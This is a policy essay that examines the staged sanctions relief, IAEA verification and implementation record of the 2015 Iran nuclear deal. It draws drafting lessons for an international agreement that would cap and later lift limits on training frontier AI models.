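# Phased Sanctions Relief under the Iran Nuclear Deal as a Model for Lifting AI Training Limits in Stages

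## The Iran nuclear deal and what an AI training halt would borrow from it

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of it. In return, the other parties lifted economic sanctions that had cut Iran off from much of the world's trade and finance. The exchange ran in stages. The main relief took effect when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, reported that Iran had carried out a list of agreed steps. More relief was to follow years later, and most of the limits on Iran's programme had expiry dates.

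An AI training halt would be an international agreement to stop or cap the training of the most capable AI models. No such agreement exists. A halt could set a ceiling on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a single model. Its drafters would also have to decide what evidence allows the parties to raise the limit, who judges that evidence, and how far the limit moves each time. The Iran deal is a detailed precedent with a short record of practice. All its parties took part from the first sanctions relief in January 2016 until the United States left on 8 May 2018. Inspectors had verified Iran's compliance before the United States left, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* (2022).

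### The parties and the bargain

Diplomats call the group that negotiated with Iran the E3/EU+3. The E3 are France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and the other three are China, Russia and the United States. American writers often call the same six states the P5+1.

Both sides negotiated under pressure. *Learning from the JCPOA Experience*, a 2022 paper that draws on interviews with people involved in the talks, recounts that tightening sanctions had weakened Iran's economy and shrunk its trade, while the E3/EU+3 saw Iran's nuclear programme advancing quickly and feared the emergence of another nuclear-armed state. Both also wanted to avoid a war. Washington had long insisted that Iran enrich no uranium, but in secret talks in Oman, US officials offered to explore a limited enrichment programme on Iranian soil. This concession opened the way to an interim agreement in November 2013, under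 which Iran froze some nuclear activities in exchange for limited sanctions relief. The 2015 deal built on that agreement.

Iran wanted more from the deal than economic relief. Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), once the deal had been successfully implemented, Iran's nuclear programme would be treated like that of any other state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of the world's states not to acquire them. The preface states the two sides' expectations separately. Iran expected the limits to give way to a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial nuclear programme. The E3/EU+3 expected to gain confidence, step by step, that the programme was peaceful.

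The dispute centered on uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed and use the small difference in weight between the isotopes to raise the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb calls for about 90%, and the same machines can produce both. Reactor fuel worries arms controllers because most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67%, the ceiling that Iran accepted, there are about 26, and at 90% there is roughly one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. These ratios are only a rough guide to the effort involved, but a state with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done much of the enrichment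 needed for a bomb.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. More or better centrifuges, a larger stock of enriched uranium and a higher level of enrichment all shorten it, and the negotiators limited each of these. Iran agreed to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its Natanz plant for ten years. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges process), enriched to no more than 3.67%, for fifteen years. Breakout time leaves out the work of building a usable weapon from the material, so it measures how much warning other states would have and is little evidence of intent.

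Much of the pressure on Iran came from secondary sanctions, which are US penalties on foreign firms and individuals for dealing with Iran. They can force a German bank or an Indian refinery to choose between its Iranian business and its access to the American market. According to *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, the sanctions that Washington agreed to stop applying were those directed at non-US persons. The ordinary embargo, which binds American companies, stayed largely in place, with exceptions such as sales of passenger aircraft.

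### Five dated steps

The UN Security Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015, and the later dates follow from that vote. The table combines the schedule in *Annex V* with dates from the Arms Control Association.

| Step | Date | What triggered it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | End of the negotiations | Draft resolution goes to the Security Council |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the Council's endorsement | Commitments take effect; all sides prepare |
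| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | IAEA report that Iran has completed the listed steps | Main UN, EU and US sanctions relief |
| Transition Day | October 2023 at the latest, as planned | Eight years after Adoption Day, or an earlier IAEA finding that all of Iran's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities (the "Broader Conclusion") | Further EU and US relief; Iran seeks to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access |
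| Termination Day | October 2025, as planned | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless the old UN sanctions have returned | The Council's resolution lapses; the EU ends its remaining nuclear sanctions |

The three months between Adoption Day and Implementation Day allowed sanctions relief to be prepared before the inspectors reported. *Annex V* required the European Union to adopt its regulation ending the sanctions, and the US president to issue the necessary waivers, with both to take effect on Implementation Day. When the IAEA's report arrived, the legal instruments were already in place and depended only on its finding, so no one had to negotiate again over whether Iran had earned its relief.

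### Two liftings with different triggers

The deal provided for lifting both sanctions on Iran and limits on its nuclear programme, but on different terms, which a drafter who borrows from it has to keep separate. The first and largest round of sanctions relief depended on Iran's performance, and the parties agreed that it would come "simultaneously with the IAEA-verified implementation" of Iran's steps. The nuclear limits were to expire on a schedule. The 3.67% enrichment ceiling, for example, was to end after fifteen years, with no inspection finding required.

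Under the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Transition Day would come after eight years or when the Broader Conclusion was reached, whichever was earlier. A favourable finding could therefore bring sanctions relief forward, but the absence of one could not delay it beyond the eight years. The limits on Iran's programme ran for fixed periods regardless of any finding or milestone, so an early Broader Conclusion would have ended some sanctions sooner without shortening the fifteen years of Iran's commitments.

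Like the Iran deal's ceiling on enrichment, an AI training halt would restrain a dangerous activity. But the natural trigger for lifting it is the one the parties used for sanctions, a finding by a trusted body that someone has met a condition. This comparison is based on the text of the agreement, not on any published analysis of the two cases together.

The reason to end an AI training halt on a finding of safety, rather than on a fixed date, is that the passage of time would prove less than it could under the Iran deal. The E3/EU+3 doubted Iran's intentions, and years of inspected good conduct are some evidence about intentions, so a date is less arbitrary there than it looks. A halt on AI training would rest largely on doubt about whether anyone can build a more capable model and keep it under control. Ten years of faithful compliance would show that the parties keep their word, but not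 that the next model is safe to train, unless researchers had used that time to learn how to make it so. A fixed date does protect the restricted party, because nobody can withhold it. Iran accepted tight limits in an agreement that also fixed when they would end. A government that joined an AI halt with a purely conditional exit would have to trust that the certifier, or a rival with influence over the certifier, would not keep making the condition harder to meet.

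### Where the two cases part

In the preamble to the Iran nuclear deal, the parties state that nobody should treat its measures as a precedent, either for other countries or in international law. *Learning from the JCPOA Experience* quotes this clause but draws lessons from the deal anyway, partly because the talks brought adversaries with decades of mistrust to an agreement, and partly because other governments, such as North Korea's, have probably studied the episode. The clause denies the deal legal force as a model, but drafters of an AI training halt could still copy mechanisms that worked and avoid ones that failed. Three differences between the cases affect which mechanisms would work in an AI training halt.

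Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for something separate, access to markets and banks, which the E3/EU+3 could take away again. In a halt between the United States and China, each government would restrict its own developers and rely on the other to do the same. Raising the cap would give each party a freedom that its rival gains at the same time, so it would be a weaker incentive than oil revenue was for Iran. The Iran negotiators also never had to decide what happens if one party meets the condition and the other does not. The cap could rise only for the party that met it, which would give that party a lead, or for neither, which would give the slower party a veto.

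Beijing already cares whether rules would bind both countries equally. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a September 2026 post by China's state broadcaster demanding that Washington first prove that any rules are "equally effective against its own companies". The nearest thing to a sanction in this field, the American control on AI chip exports, is one-sided. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Access to better chips could in principle serve as relief, but the same administration tightened the controls that month, and a country that received better chips during a halt would be better placed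 to race once the halt ended.

The cases differ more sharply in reversibility. Sanctions can be reimposed, and the deal's snapback procedure restored the UN measures unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Even so, the two sides carried unequal risks. *Learning from the JCPOA Experience* reports some negotiators and officials' view that many American commitments were easy to undo, while some Iranian ones, such as the alteration of the Arak reactor, were close to permanent. Iran has maintained that its later breaches are fully reversible, which is plausible for uranium stocks because enriched uranium can be diluted or shipped abroad.

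Training an AI model cannot be reversed the way sanctions relief can. The developer can delete the model's files, but an inspector would have to be sure that no copy survived, and the developer would keep what it learned from the training. If the parties raise a cap too early, restoring the old cap would stop the next model but would not remove the existing one. Under the Iran deal, a verified finding led to sanctions relief, which was easy to reverse. In an AI halt, it would lead to training that could not be undone, so an error by the certifier would do more harm.

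The remaining difference is the certifier. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had decades of inspection experience before 2015, so the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* could call for methods that inspectors already understood, including electronic seals, continuous measurement of enrichment levels and surveillance of centrifuge parts. The interview paper concludes that the deal would have been very unlikely without the agency, whose role allowed technical questions to be handled separately from political ones.

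AI has no comparable inspectorate, and the technology for verifying limits on training is at an early stage. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that a US government centre and industry form a consortium to prototype verification technologies, set up hardware testbeds and build a first fully verifiable data centre. An inspectorate would also need to count something that relates to danger. For Iran, officials could use kilograms of uranium and numbers of centrifuges to estimate breakout time. Training compute can be counted too, but better training methods can extract more capability from the same number of operations, so the risk from a fixed amount of compute may grow.

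### Calls to pace AI in 2026

How a limit ends is now a practical question because prominent people are asking for limits. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, a term that IFP considers vague. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which developers improve their models. On 30 November he called for the government to have the power to halt development temporarily, The Business Times reports in *‘Beyond our control’*. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing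 human control?*.

These proposals already mix dates with conditions. Amodei wants an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. He also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A regulator would block a model that crossed a threshold without matching progress in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes both ideas and notes that his essay gives no values for the thresholds.

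A full halt has less support. Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", a claim that Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international slowdown. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping did agree in September to open a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. By mid-November, Bessent had not said whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).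 The agreement that Bessent announced after the leaders met in Shenzhen that month concerned human involvement in military decisions, not training.

On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress observes that this objection depends on the premise that China won't pause, and that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the American calculation.

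## What Iran had to do before the first relief, and how inspectors checked it

The first relief depended on a list of twelve entries in paragraph 15 of *Annex V*. Most are only references to numbered paragraphs in Annex I, which sets out each nuclear limit in detail. Iran had to complete the first eleven entries before the IAEA could certify the milestone, and it had one more year for the twelfth.

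The list covers both routes to a bomb, enriched uranium and plutonium. To limit enriched uranium, Iran had to remove centrifuges and shrink its stock. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, and Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak could have produced plutonium suited to weapons. It would have burned natural uranium, with heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) to sustain the reaction, so it needed no enrichment plant. Iran had to remove the reactor's calandria, the vessel that holds the core, and fill the openings with concrete.

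Two IAEA reports show the change. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (18 November 2015) gives the starting figures, and *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (16 January 2016) is the five-page certificate. In the table, IR-1 is Iran's oldest type of centrifuge and IR-2m is a more advanced one.

| Item | Autumn 2015 | 16 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | 15,420 IR-1 and 1,008 IR-2m | No more than 5,060 IR-1 |
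| Centrifuges at Fordow, the smaller plant | 2,710 IR-1 | No more than 1,044 IR-1, none of them enriching uranium |
| Enriched uranium | 8,305.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 5% | No more than 300 kg, enriched up to 3.67%, including the equivalent in other chemical forms |
| Arak reactor core | Original vessel inside the unfinished reactor | Vessel out of the reactor, its openings full of concrete |
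| Heavy water | Production plant outside safeguards; no stock figure | No more than 130 tonnes, with stock and output open to monitoring |

Across the two plants, the number of installed machines fell from 19,138 to at most 6,104. The stock of enriched uranium fell by more than 96%. The actual cut was larger, because the November figure excludes uranium that Iran had converted from gas into other forms.

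Iran did this work in the 90 days after Adoption Day. By 15 November, four weeks in, it had taken 4,272 centrifuges out of the main hall at Natanz. The surplus machines stayed in the country, in a neighbouring hall under continuous IAEA monitoring, so Iran could have reinstalled them. The surplus uranium was harder to recover, since Iran had either sold it abroad or diluted it back to the natural level.

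### How the drafters built the milestone

Inspectors could count, measure or look at almost everything on the list. The certificate breaks the eleven entries into 40 findings. One is that Iran had disabled a row of centrifuges at its pilot plant by taking out the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. Another is that Iran had welded the pipework of its test machines so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. This let Iran go on testing new centrifuges but stopped it from keeping the uranium they enriched.

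Before the milestone, Iran and the other parties also had to agree on a template for describing each centrifuge type and on a procedure for measuring the performance of three of those types. With the procedure already agreed, they would have had a way to settle a dispute about a machine's output if one had come up in year six.

The drafters relied on things inspectors could count, so the certificate did not cover Iran's intentions and could not rule out hidden plants. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was not enriching above 3.67% "at any of its declared nuclear facilities". Two months earlier, the agency had said it could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared nuclear material. It still could not do so when it issued the certificate, but paragraph 15 did not require that assurance. That question was left to the Broader Conclusion, which could bring the second round of relief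 forward.

A single IAEA report triggered all of the first sanctions relief. The agency's Director General sent it to the IAEA Board of Governors and the Security Council at the same time, and neither body voted on whether the evidence was good enough. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) of 26 February, the first regular report after the milestone, records that the Council's earlier sanctions resolutions ended when it received the certifying report. The month before the certifying report, the Board had decided that its own resolutions on Iran would end in the same way. This spared Iran another negotiation, but nobody would check the finding again, so a mistaken report would still have triggered all of the relief.

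Relief came on the same day as the report, but Iran had already poured the concrete and shipped the uranium by then. It had to trust that the waivers and regulations its partners had prepared would take effect. The drafters limited this risk by keeping the gap between Iran's work and the relief to about three months and by defining Implementation Day in *Annex V* as the day of both the report and the relief, so a report without relief would not have counted.

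The twelfth entry shows which work the drafters thought could wait until after the first relief. At Fordow, Iran had to remove the surplus centrifuges, the gas pipework and the stations that feed uranium in and draw it off before it received any relief. It had another year to clear out electrical cabling, control cabinets, vacuum pumps and mounting blocks. A plant with cabling but no centrifuges cannot enrich uranium, so the other parties gave up little by granting relief before this work was finished. Similarly, at Arak, Iran had to disable the old core before relief but could design and build the replacement reactor afterward, which would take years and also involved duties for the E3/EU+3.

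### The inquiry into past weapons work

After 2002 the IAEA grew increasingly concerned that Iranian military bodies were working on a nuclear weapon. In 2011 it set out its evidence in twelve areas, from detonators to the design of a missile payload. The negotiators had to decide whether Iran must resolve these questions before sanctions were lifted, and they chose to require only that it complete an agreed procedure for addressing them.

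The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* required Iran to complete, by 15 October 2015, a "Roadmap" of activities agreed with the IAEA. The Director General would deliver a final assessment by 15 December, and the E3+3 would then submit a resolution to the agency's board "with a view to closing the issue". *Annex V* listed this duty under Adoption Day, so it was not among the steps the agency had to certify in January. Neither text specified what the assessment had to find.

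Iran sent written explanations on 15 August, and the agency replied with questions on 8 September. Expert meetings followed, and the agency took samples at Parchin, a military complex where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran answered some questions but would not discuss metalwork that it said had no nuclear use. It also would not discuss computer modelling of explosives because, it said, the work was for conventional weapons.

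The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contradicted Iran on important points. Iran had denied having a coordinated weapons programme. The agency assessed that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating such work, and that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device on computers before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. Iran said that a building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for explosives, but the samples showed no sign of this. Satellite images taken after the agency first asked for access in February 2012 showed demolition, earth-moving and a refurbished building. The agency concluded that this activity had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

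Other findings were more favourable to Iran. The agency assessed that the weapons work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it had no credible signs of such work after 2009. USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* reproduces these passages. On 15 December the board noted that Iran had completed every activity on schedule and closed the item.

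Iran therefore met the condition even though the agency did not believe all of its answers. There is a good case for not requiring satisfactory answers. Past research cannot be undone, and such a requirement would have let anyone who wanted to block the deal dispute the answers indefinitely. The ceilings on uranium and centrifuges also worked the same way whatever had happened in 2003. The drawback was that inspectors began their new task without a full account of what Iranian scientists already knew, which would have helped them recognise a restart of that research. Iran also learned that it could give incomplete answers and still receive relief.

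### What inspectors could see

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the IAEA check what Iran declared. In 2015 Iran's declarations covered 18 nuclear facilities and nine smaller locations in hospitals. The Iran deal added three kinds of access.

The Arms Control Association's *Monitoring Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2022) explains that the Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, is voluntary. The IAEA regarded the protocol as essential for any assurance about undeclared nuclear activity. Iran had applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. On Implementation Day, Iran began applying it again provisionally, without waiting for its parliament to ratify it.

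Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to give the IAEA design information for a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required this only before nuclear material arrived. Iran applied the modified rule almost at once, sending the agency early design information on 15 February 2016 for two power reactors planned at Bushehr.

Under the deal's own monitoring measures, inspectors could follow uranium and centrifuges through each stage of production. They could monitor all uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, for 25 years. For 20 years they could count and number rotor tubes and bellows, two centrifuge parts that are hard to make. For 15 years they could enter the Natanz buildings daily on request. Electronic seals and enrichment monitors sent readings to inspectors automatically. To supply a secret plant, Iran would have had to divert uranium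 and centrifuges despite this monitoring, or get them from sources the inspectors did not know about.

Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150, and generally to accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. The IAEA put the cost of verification at €9.2 million a year and planned to cover all of it in 2016 with voluntary contributions. Two years later, it still needed €5.1 million of the same yearly sum from such contributions (IAEA 2018). If donors had stopped contributing, the IAEA would have lost part of its budget, and the deal contained no remedy for that.

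### The 24-day limit on access disputes

The hardest negotiations over inspection concerned places that Iran had not declared. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* laid down a sequence with a time limit:

1. The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for clarification.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it requests access and gives its reasons in writing. Iran may propose another way to settle the concern.
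3. If the two sides have found no solution within 14 days of the request, the matter goes to the Joint Commission, a body made up of the parties to the deal.
4. The commission has seven days to advise on what Iran must do. It decides by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members.
5. Iran has three days to carry it out.

The voting rule mattered more than the number of days. The United States, the three European states and the EU held five of the eight votes, so they could decide an access dispute even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

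Critics focused on the delay in reaching suspicious sites. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* objected that the agency had to explain its concerns to Iran before it could visit one. The delay could last longer than the familiar figure of 24 days, because that limit runs from the formal request for access and the text sets no deadline for the earlier exchange of explanations. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, answered that 24 days was a maximum and that the commission could cut it to 18 by deciding in one day. It also argued that access to uranium mines and mills made diversion to a secret plant very unlikely.

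The Carnegie Endowment (2015), a Washington think tank, noted that the IAEA was not a party to the deal and would inspect under its own legal authority. The 24-day procedure added to that authority and did not replace it.

The harm a 24-day delay could do depends on what inspectors are looking for. At Parchin, more than three years passed between the first request and the first visit, and Iran had altered the site so heavily that the results were inconclusive. A 24-day limit is a great improvement on that, and a plant full of centrifuges would be hard to remove in that time, but a computer model of a bomb could be deleted in an afternoon. The deal banned such modelling in Section T, a list of activities that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device, but included no inspection routine for that ban.

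### Who decided what counted

The Joint Commission also settled questions that the deal's text left open. It met at least every quarter, with the EU's foreign policy chief as coordinator, and decided most matters by consensus, so any member, including Iran, could block them. It could approve a new type of centrifuge for mechanical testing, or exempt a batch of Iranian-made fuel from the 300 kg ceiling after finding that it could not easily be turned back into gas. It could also give guidance on "other implementation matters". Its work was confidential unless it decided otherwise.

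These technical rulings became a political problem because they were confidential. In September 2016 critics in Washington disclosed that the commission had exempted some Iranian material and equipment from the limits before Implementation Day. In December the EU authorised publication of eight documents, some dated 6 January 2016, ten days before the certificate. The office of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, described them as "merely providing clarifications", according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (2016).

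Both descriptions can be accurate. Someone had to decide, for instance, whether to count uranium stuck in a processing plant's pipes. But excluding such material makes it easier to stay under a ceiling, and for almost a year outsiders could not see the rules behind the finding that Iran held no more than 300 kg.

Leaving material out of the count could greatly reduce the reported stock. *Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Halves After Flirting with Limit*, a Reuters report (Murphy, 2017), puts the stock at 101.7 kg on 18 February 2017, half its earlier level, after 99.9 kg stuck in equipment at Isfahan had dropped out of the count. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran*, Iran could take steps, under IAEA verification, to make such material "unrecoverable". The agency was therefore checking a physical change, which gives some protection against abuse, but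 almost all of the fall in the reported stock came from a counting rule.

### The record from January 2016 to May 2018

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted five IAEA reports on verification in Iran in 2016. Trend, a regional news agency citing Iran's state news service, gave a total of ten by February 2018, which appears to include the January 2016 certificate. The tenth report put Iran's enriched uranium stock at 109.5 kg, a little over a third of the deal's ceiling.

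In its reports, the IAEA listed measurements and left governments to judge whether Iran was complying. The first regular report, in February 2016, recorded that 5,060 centrifuges remained at Natanz, that Iran had not enriched uranium above 3.67%, that Fordow held no nuclear material, and that inspectors had received daily access when they asked for it. Stephen Mull, the US official in charge of implementation, gave his government's judgment in May 2016, when he told a Senate committee that all participants had implemented the deal.

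#### Two heavy-water overruns

The IAEA found Iran above a limit twice, both times the 130-tonne limit on heavy water. On 17 February 2016 its inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes. They had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and within a week that shipment had left Iran and the stock was back under the limit. On 25 October the agency verified a stock of 130.0 tonnes, and on 8 November it measured 130.1 (IAEA, 2016). Iran then shipped 11 tonnes to Oman, and by February 2017 the stock was 124.2 tonnes.

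Iran exceeded the heavy water ceiling twice, by 0.7% and then by less than 0.1%. The US State Department (2016) described the second overrun as slight. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Fourth Iran Deal Report* took it more seriously, because Iran kept producing heavy water for two weeks after the agency warned that it had reached the cap, even though heavy water is easy to dilute and dump. FDD's *Concerns about a Reduction of Transparency in IAEA Reporting* (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, called the excess intentional but conceded that it did not materially affect breakout time.

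The critics were right that Iran was testing how firmly the other parties would hold it to the 130-tonne figure for heavy water, or at least was careless about it. The wording of the deal had made this easier. Annex I estimated Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and required Iran to make any excess available for export, but it did not explicitly cap the stock. Iran could therefore claim that heavy water awaiting a buyer was within the rules, while the certificate and later reports treated 130 tonnes as a ceiling. An explicit maximum, like the 300 kg for uranium, would have left less room for dispute.

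#### Too little detail

Before the deal, the agency had reported Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. In February 2016 it reported only that the stock had not exceeded 300 kg. FDD complained in a memo about this loss of detail. Readers told only that the limit held cannot tell whether the stock is stable or approaching the limit, or check how the agency reached that conclusion.

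The agency began to publish more figures in early 2017, which the United States welcomed. Iran's ambassador objected to "confidential safeguard information under the pretext of transparency" and asked for reports that were "as concise as possible", according to the Arms Control Association. Iran had a legitimate interest in its industrial secrets, and the deal promised to protect them. But the parties had never agreed how much detail the public reports should contain, so that depended on the agency's judgement and on pressure from both sides.

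#### Military sites

In early 2017 the Institute for Science and International Security, in its *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report*, doubted that inspectors had visited any military site and urged the IAEA to start verifying the bans in Section T. The agency's reports did not settle whether inspectors had visited one. In a report issued after the American withdrawal, quoted in Arms Control Law's *IAEA Continues to Verify Iran's Compliance with JCPOA* (2019), the agency wrote that it had visited all the sites "which it needed to visit".

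Defenders of the deal think this is how inspection should work. The deal required the agency to keep requests to the necessary minimum and not to use them to interfere with Iranian military activity, so it needed a reason to ask. World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation* reports that Yukiya Amano, the Director General, considered the agency's verification capability in Iran "much stronger than it has ever been". Critics reply that weapons design needs no uranium and would probably take place at military sites, so an agency that waits for evidence may not find any. The public reports could not settle this argument because they did not show whether the agency had looked for such work and found none, or had not looked.

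#### The nuclear archive

On 30 April 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files on Iran's earlier weapons programme that he said Israeli agents had taken from a secret archive in Tehran. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 findings, including that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisational structure suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear weapon.

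The archive undermined Iran's account more than the agency's. Iran had told inspectors in 2015 that no nuclear weapons programme had existed, while the agency had concluded that one probably had. The agency had also reported information that the programme's staff fully recorded their work when it stopped in 2003. Records that old cannot show whether Iran exceeded a limit in 2016 or 2017, and Section T banned designing and developing weapons components but did not mention keeping old files. The archive does suggest that Iran wanted to preserve what it had learned, and it supports earlier warnings that the 2015 inquiry closed too soon.

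#### How much 28 months can show

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, a little under 28 months after Implementation Day. That was long enough to show that the milestone worked as the drafters intended. Iran did the listed work, and the agency could check it with measurements precise enough to detect an excess of 100 kilograms of heavy water in a stock of 130 tonnes. Iran corrected both overruns without any other party having to reimpose sanctions.

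The inspection record is much weaker evidence about Iran's intentions. Most of the enrichment limits were to run for ten or fifteen years, and Iran had strong reasons to comply early on, while it was still waiting for investment and trade. Inspectors would have reported the same results whether the government had given up on weapons or meant to wait until the limits expired. The record also cannot show how Iran would have acted once it was free to install better centrifuges, because the deal never reached that stage with all the parties still taking part.

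### A drafting rule for AI limits

Implementation Day came once inspectors had confirmed that Iran was within its limits. The closest parallel in an AI training halt is its start, when governments would declare their large data centres and stop training runs above the cap. A list like the one in paragraph 15 would suit that stage well. Each entry would be a number or a physical condition, and a single report would bring everyone's obligations into force on the same day.

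Lifting the halt is different because the certifier would have to judge whether developers can safely train a more capable model. The nearest equivalent in the Iran deal is the inquiry into past weapons work, which also depended on what people knew and could do. For that inquiry, the deal required only a completed procedure. If an AI agreement did the same, the cap would rise once developers had submitted their safety evaluations, whatever the results.

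The deal's text and record imply a rule that no published proposal for AI includes. Each condition should be a count where a count can settle it, and should otherwise state the finding that the certifier must reach. The condition "The developer has completed the agreed tests" would repeat the weakness of the 2015 inquiry. The parties could avoid that weakness by writing "The certifier has run the agreed tests, and every result was below the agreed threshold," but they would have to agree on the tests and the threshold in advance, which may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

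The parties should also state the limit as a maximum, not an estimate of need, and publish the counting rules before the first certificate, including whether further training of an existing model uses up part of the allowance. They should allow fewer deferrals than there were at Fordow. The E3/EU+3 could leave cabling and pumps for a later year because they did not affect breakout time and sanctions could return if Iran failed to finish. An AI agreement would have no such fallback, because nobody can undo a training run.

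## What was lifted at each milestone, and how much relief reached Iran

The legal form in which the other parties lifted each sanction strongly affected how much relief Iran got. A government can repeal a sanction, suspend it, or leave it in law and promise not to apply it. The difference matters little to a trader shipping one cargo of oil, but it matters to a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a gas field, because the company needs the relief to last twenty years.

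### What came first and what waited

Most of *Annex II* lists the sanctions to be lifted. From Implementation Day, European companies could again buy Iranian oil and gas, insure Iranian cargoes, open offices in Iran and send money to Iranian banks without authorisation. The United States stopped penalising foreign firms for similar business, and for dealing with Iran's central bank, ports and car industry. It also agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets, pistachios and caviar.

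The EU kept its arms embargo and missile-related restrictions until Transition Day, and the EU and the United States left some people and companies on their sanctions lists until then. Iran therefore got most of the economic relief before it could buy goods that would help it arm itself. If Iran had broken the deal in its second year, the other parties would have lost some economic pressure, which they could rebuild, but they would not have sold it missile parts. After January 2016, however, they had little of economic value left to offer in return for further steps.

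### Repealed, suspended or waived

Each authority chose a different legal form. The table combines the commitments in *Annex II* with the timetable in *Annex V*. The table's last column is an inference from the legal forms.

| Authority | January 2016 | Planned for Transition Day | How the sanction could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Ended most economic provisions of its sanctions regulation; only suspended the matching provisions of the underlying Council decision | End the suspended provisions; lift the arms and missile measures | A new regulation, resting on a decision that still existed |
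| US president, under statutes | Waived the sanctions | Ask Congress to repeal or amend the statutes | The president stops renewing the waivers |
| US president, under executive orders | Ended four orders and parts of a fifth | No further step | A new order |
| US Treasury lists | Removed a first group of names | Remove a second group | The Treasury lists them again |
| UN Security Council | Ended the provisions of seven resolutions, subject to re-imposition | No further step | The snapback procedure |

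In EU law, a Council decision sets the policy and binds the member states, while a regulation binds companies directly. Ending the regulation's provisions freed European companies at once. Suspending the decision kept the political basis for sanctions in place, so governments would not have to start over if they wanted to restore them.

American relief had the weakest legal form. Congress had written the main sanctions into statutes that let the president waive them for 120 or 180 days at a time, depending on the law, so relief lasted only while presidents kept renewing the waivers. For Transition Day, the United States promised only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate". A president cannot commit Congress to a vote, and in 2015 most members of both houses opposed the deal. Relief also came from ending executive orders, but a president can easily issue new ones. Donald Trump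 did so on 6 August 2018, three months after he left the deal, with an order entitled "Reimposing Certain Sanctions With Respect to Iran".

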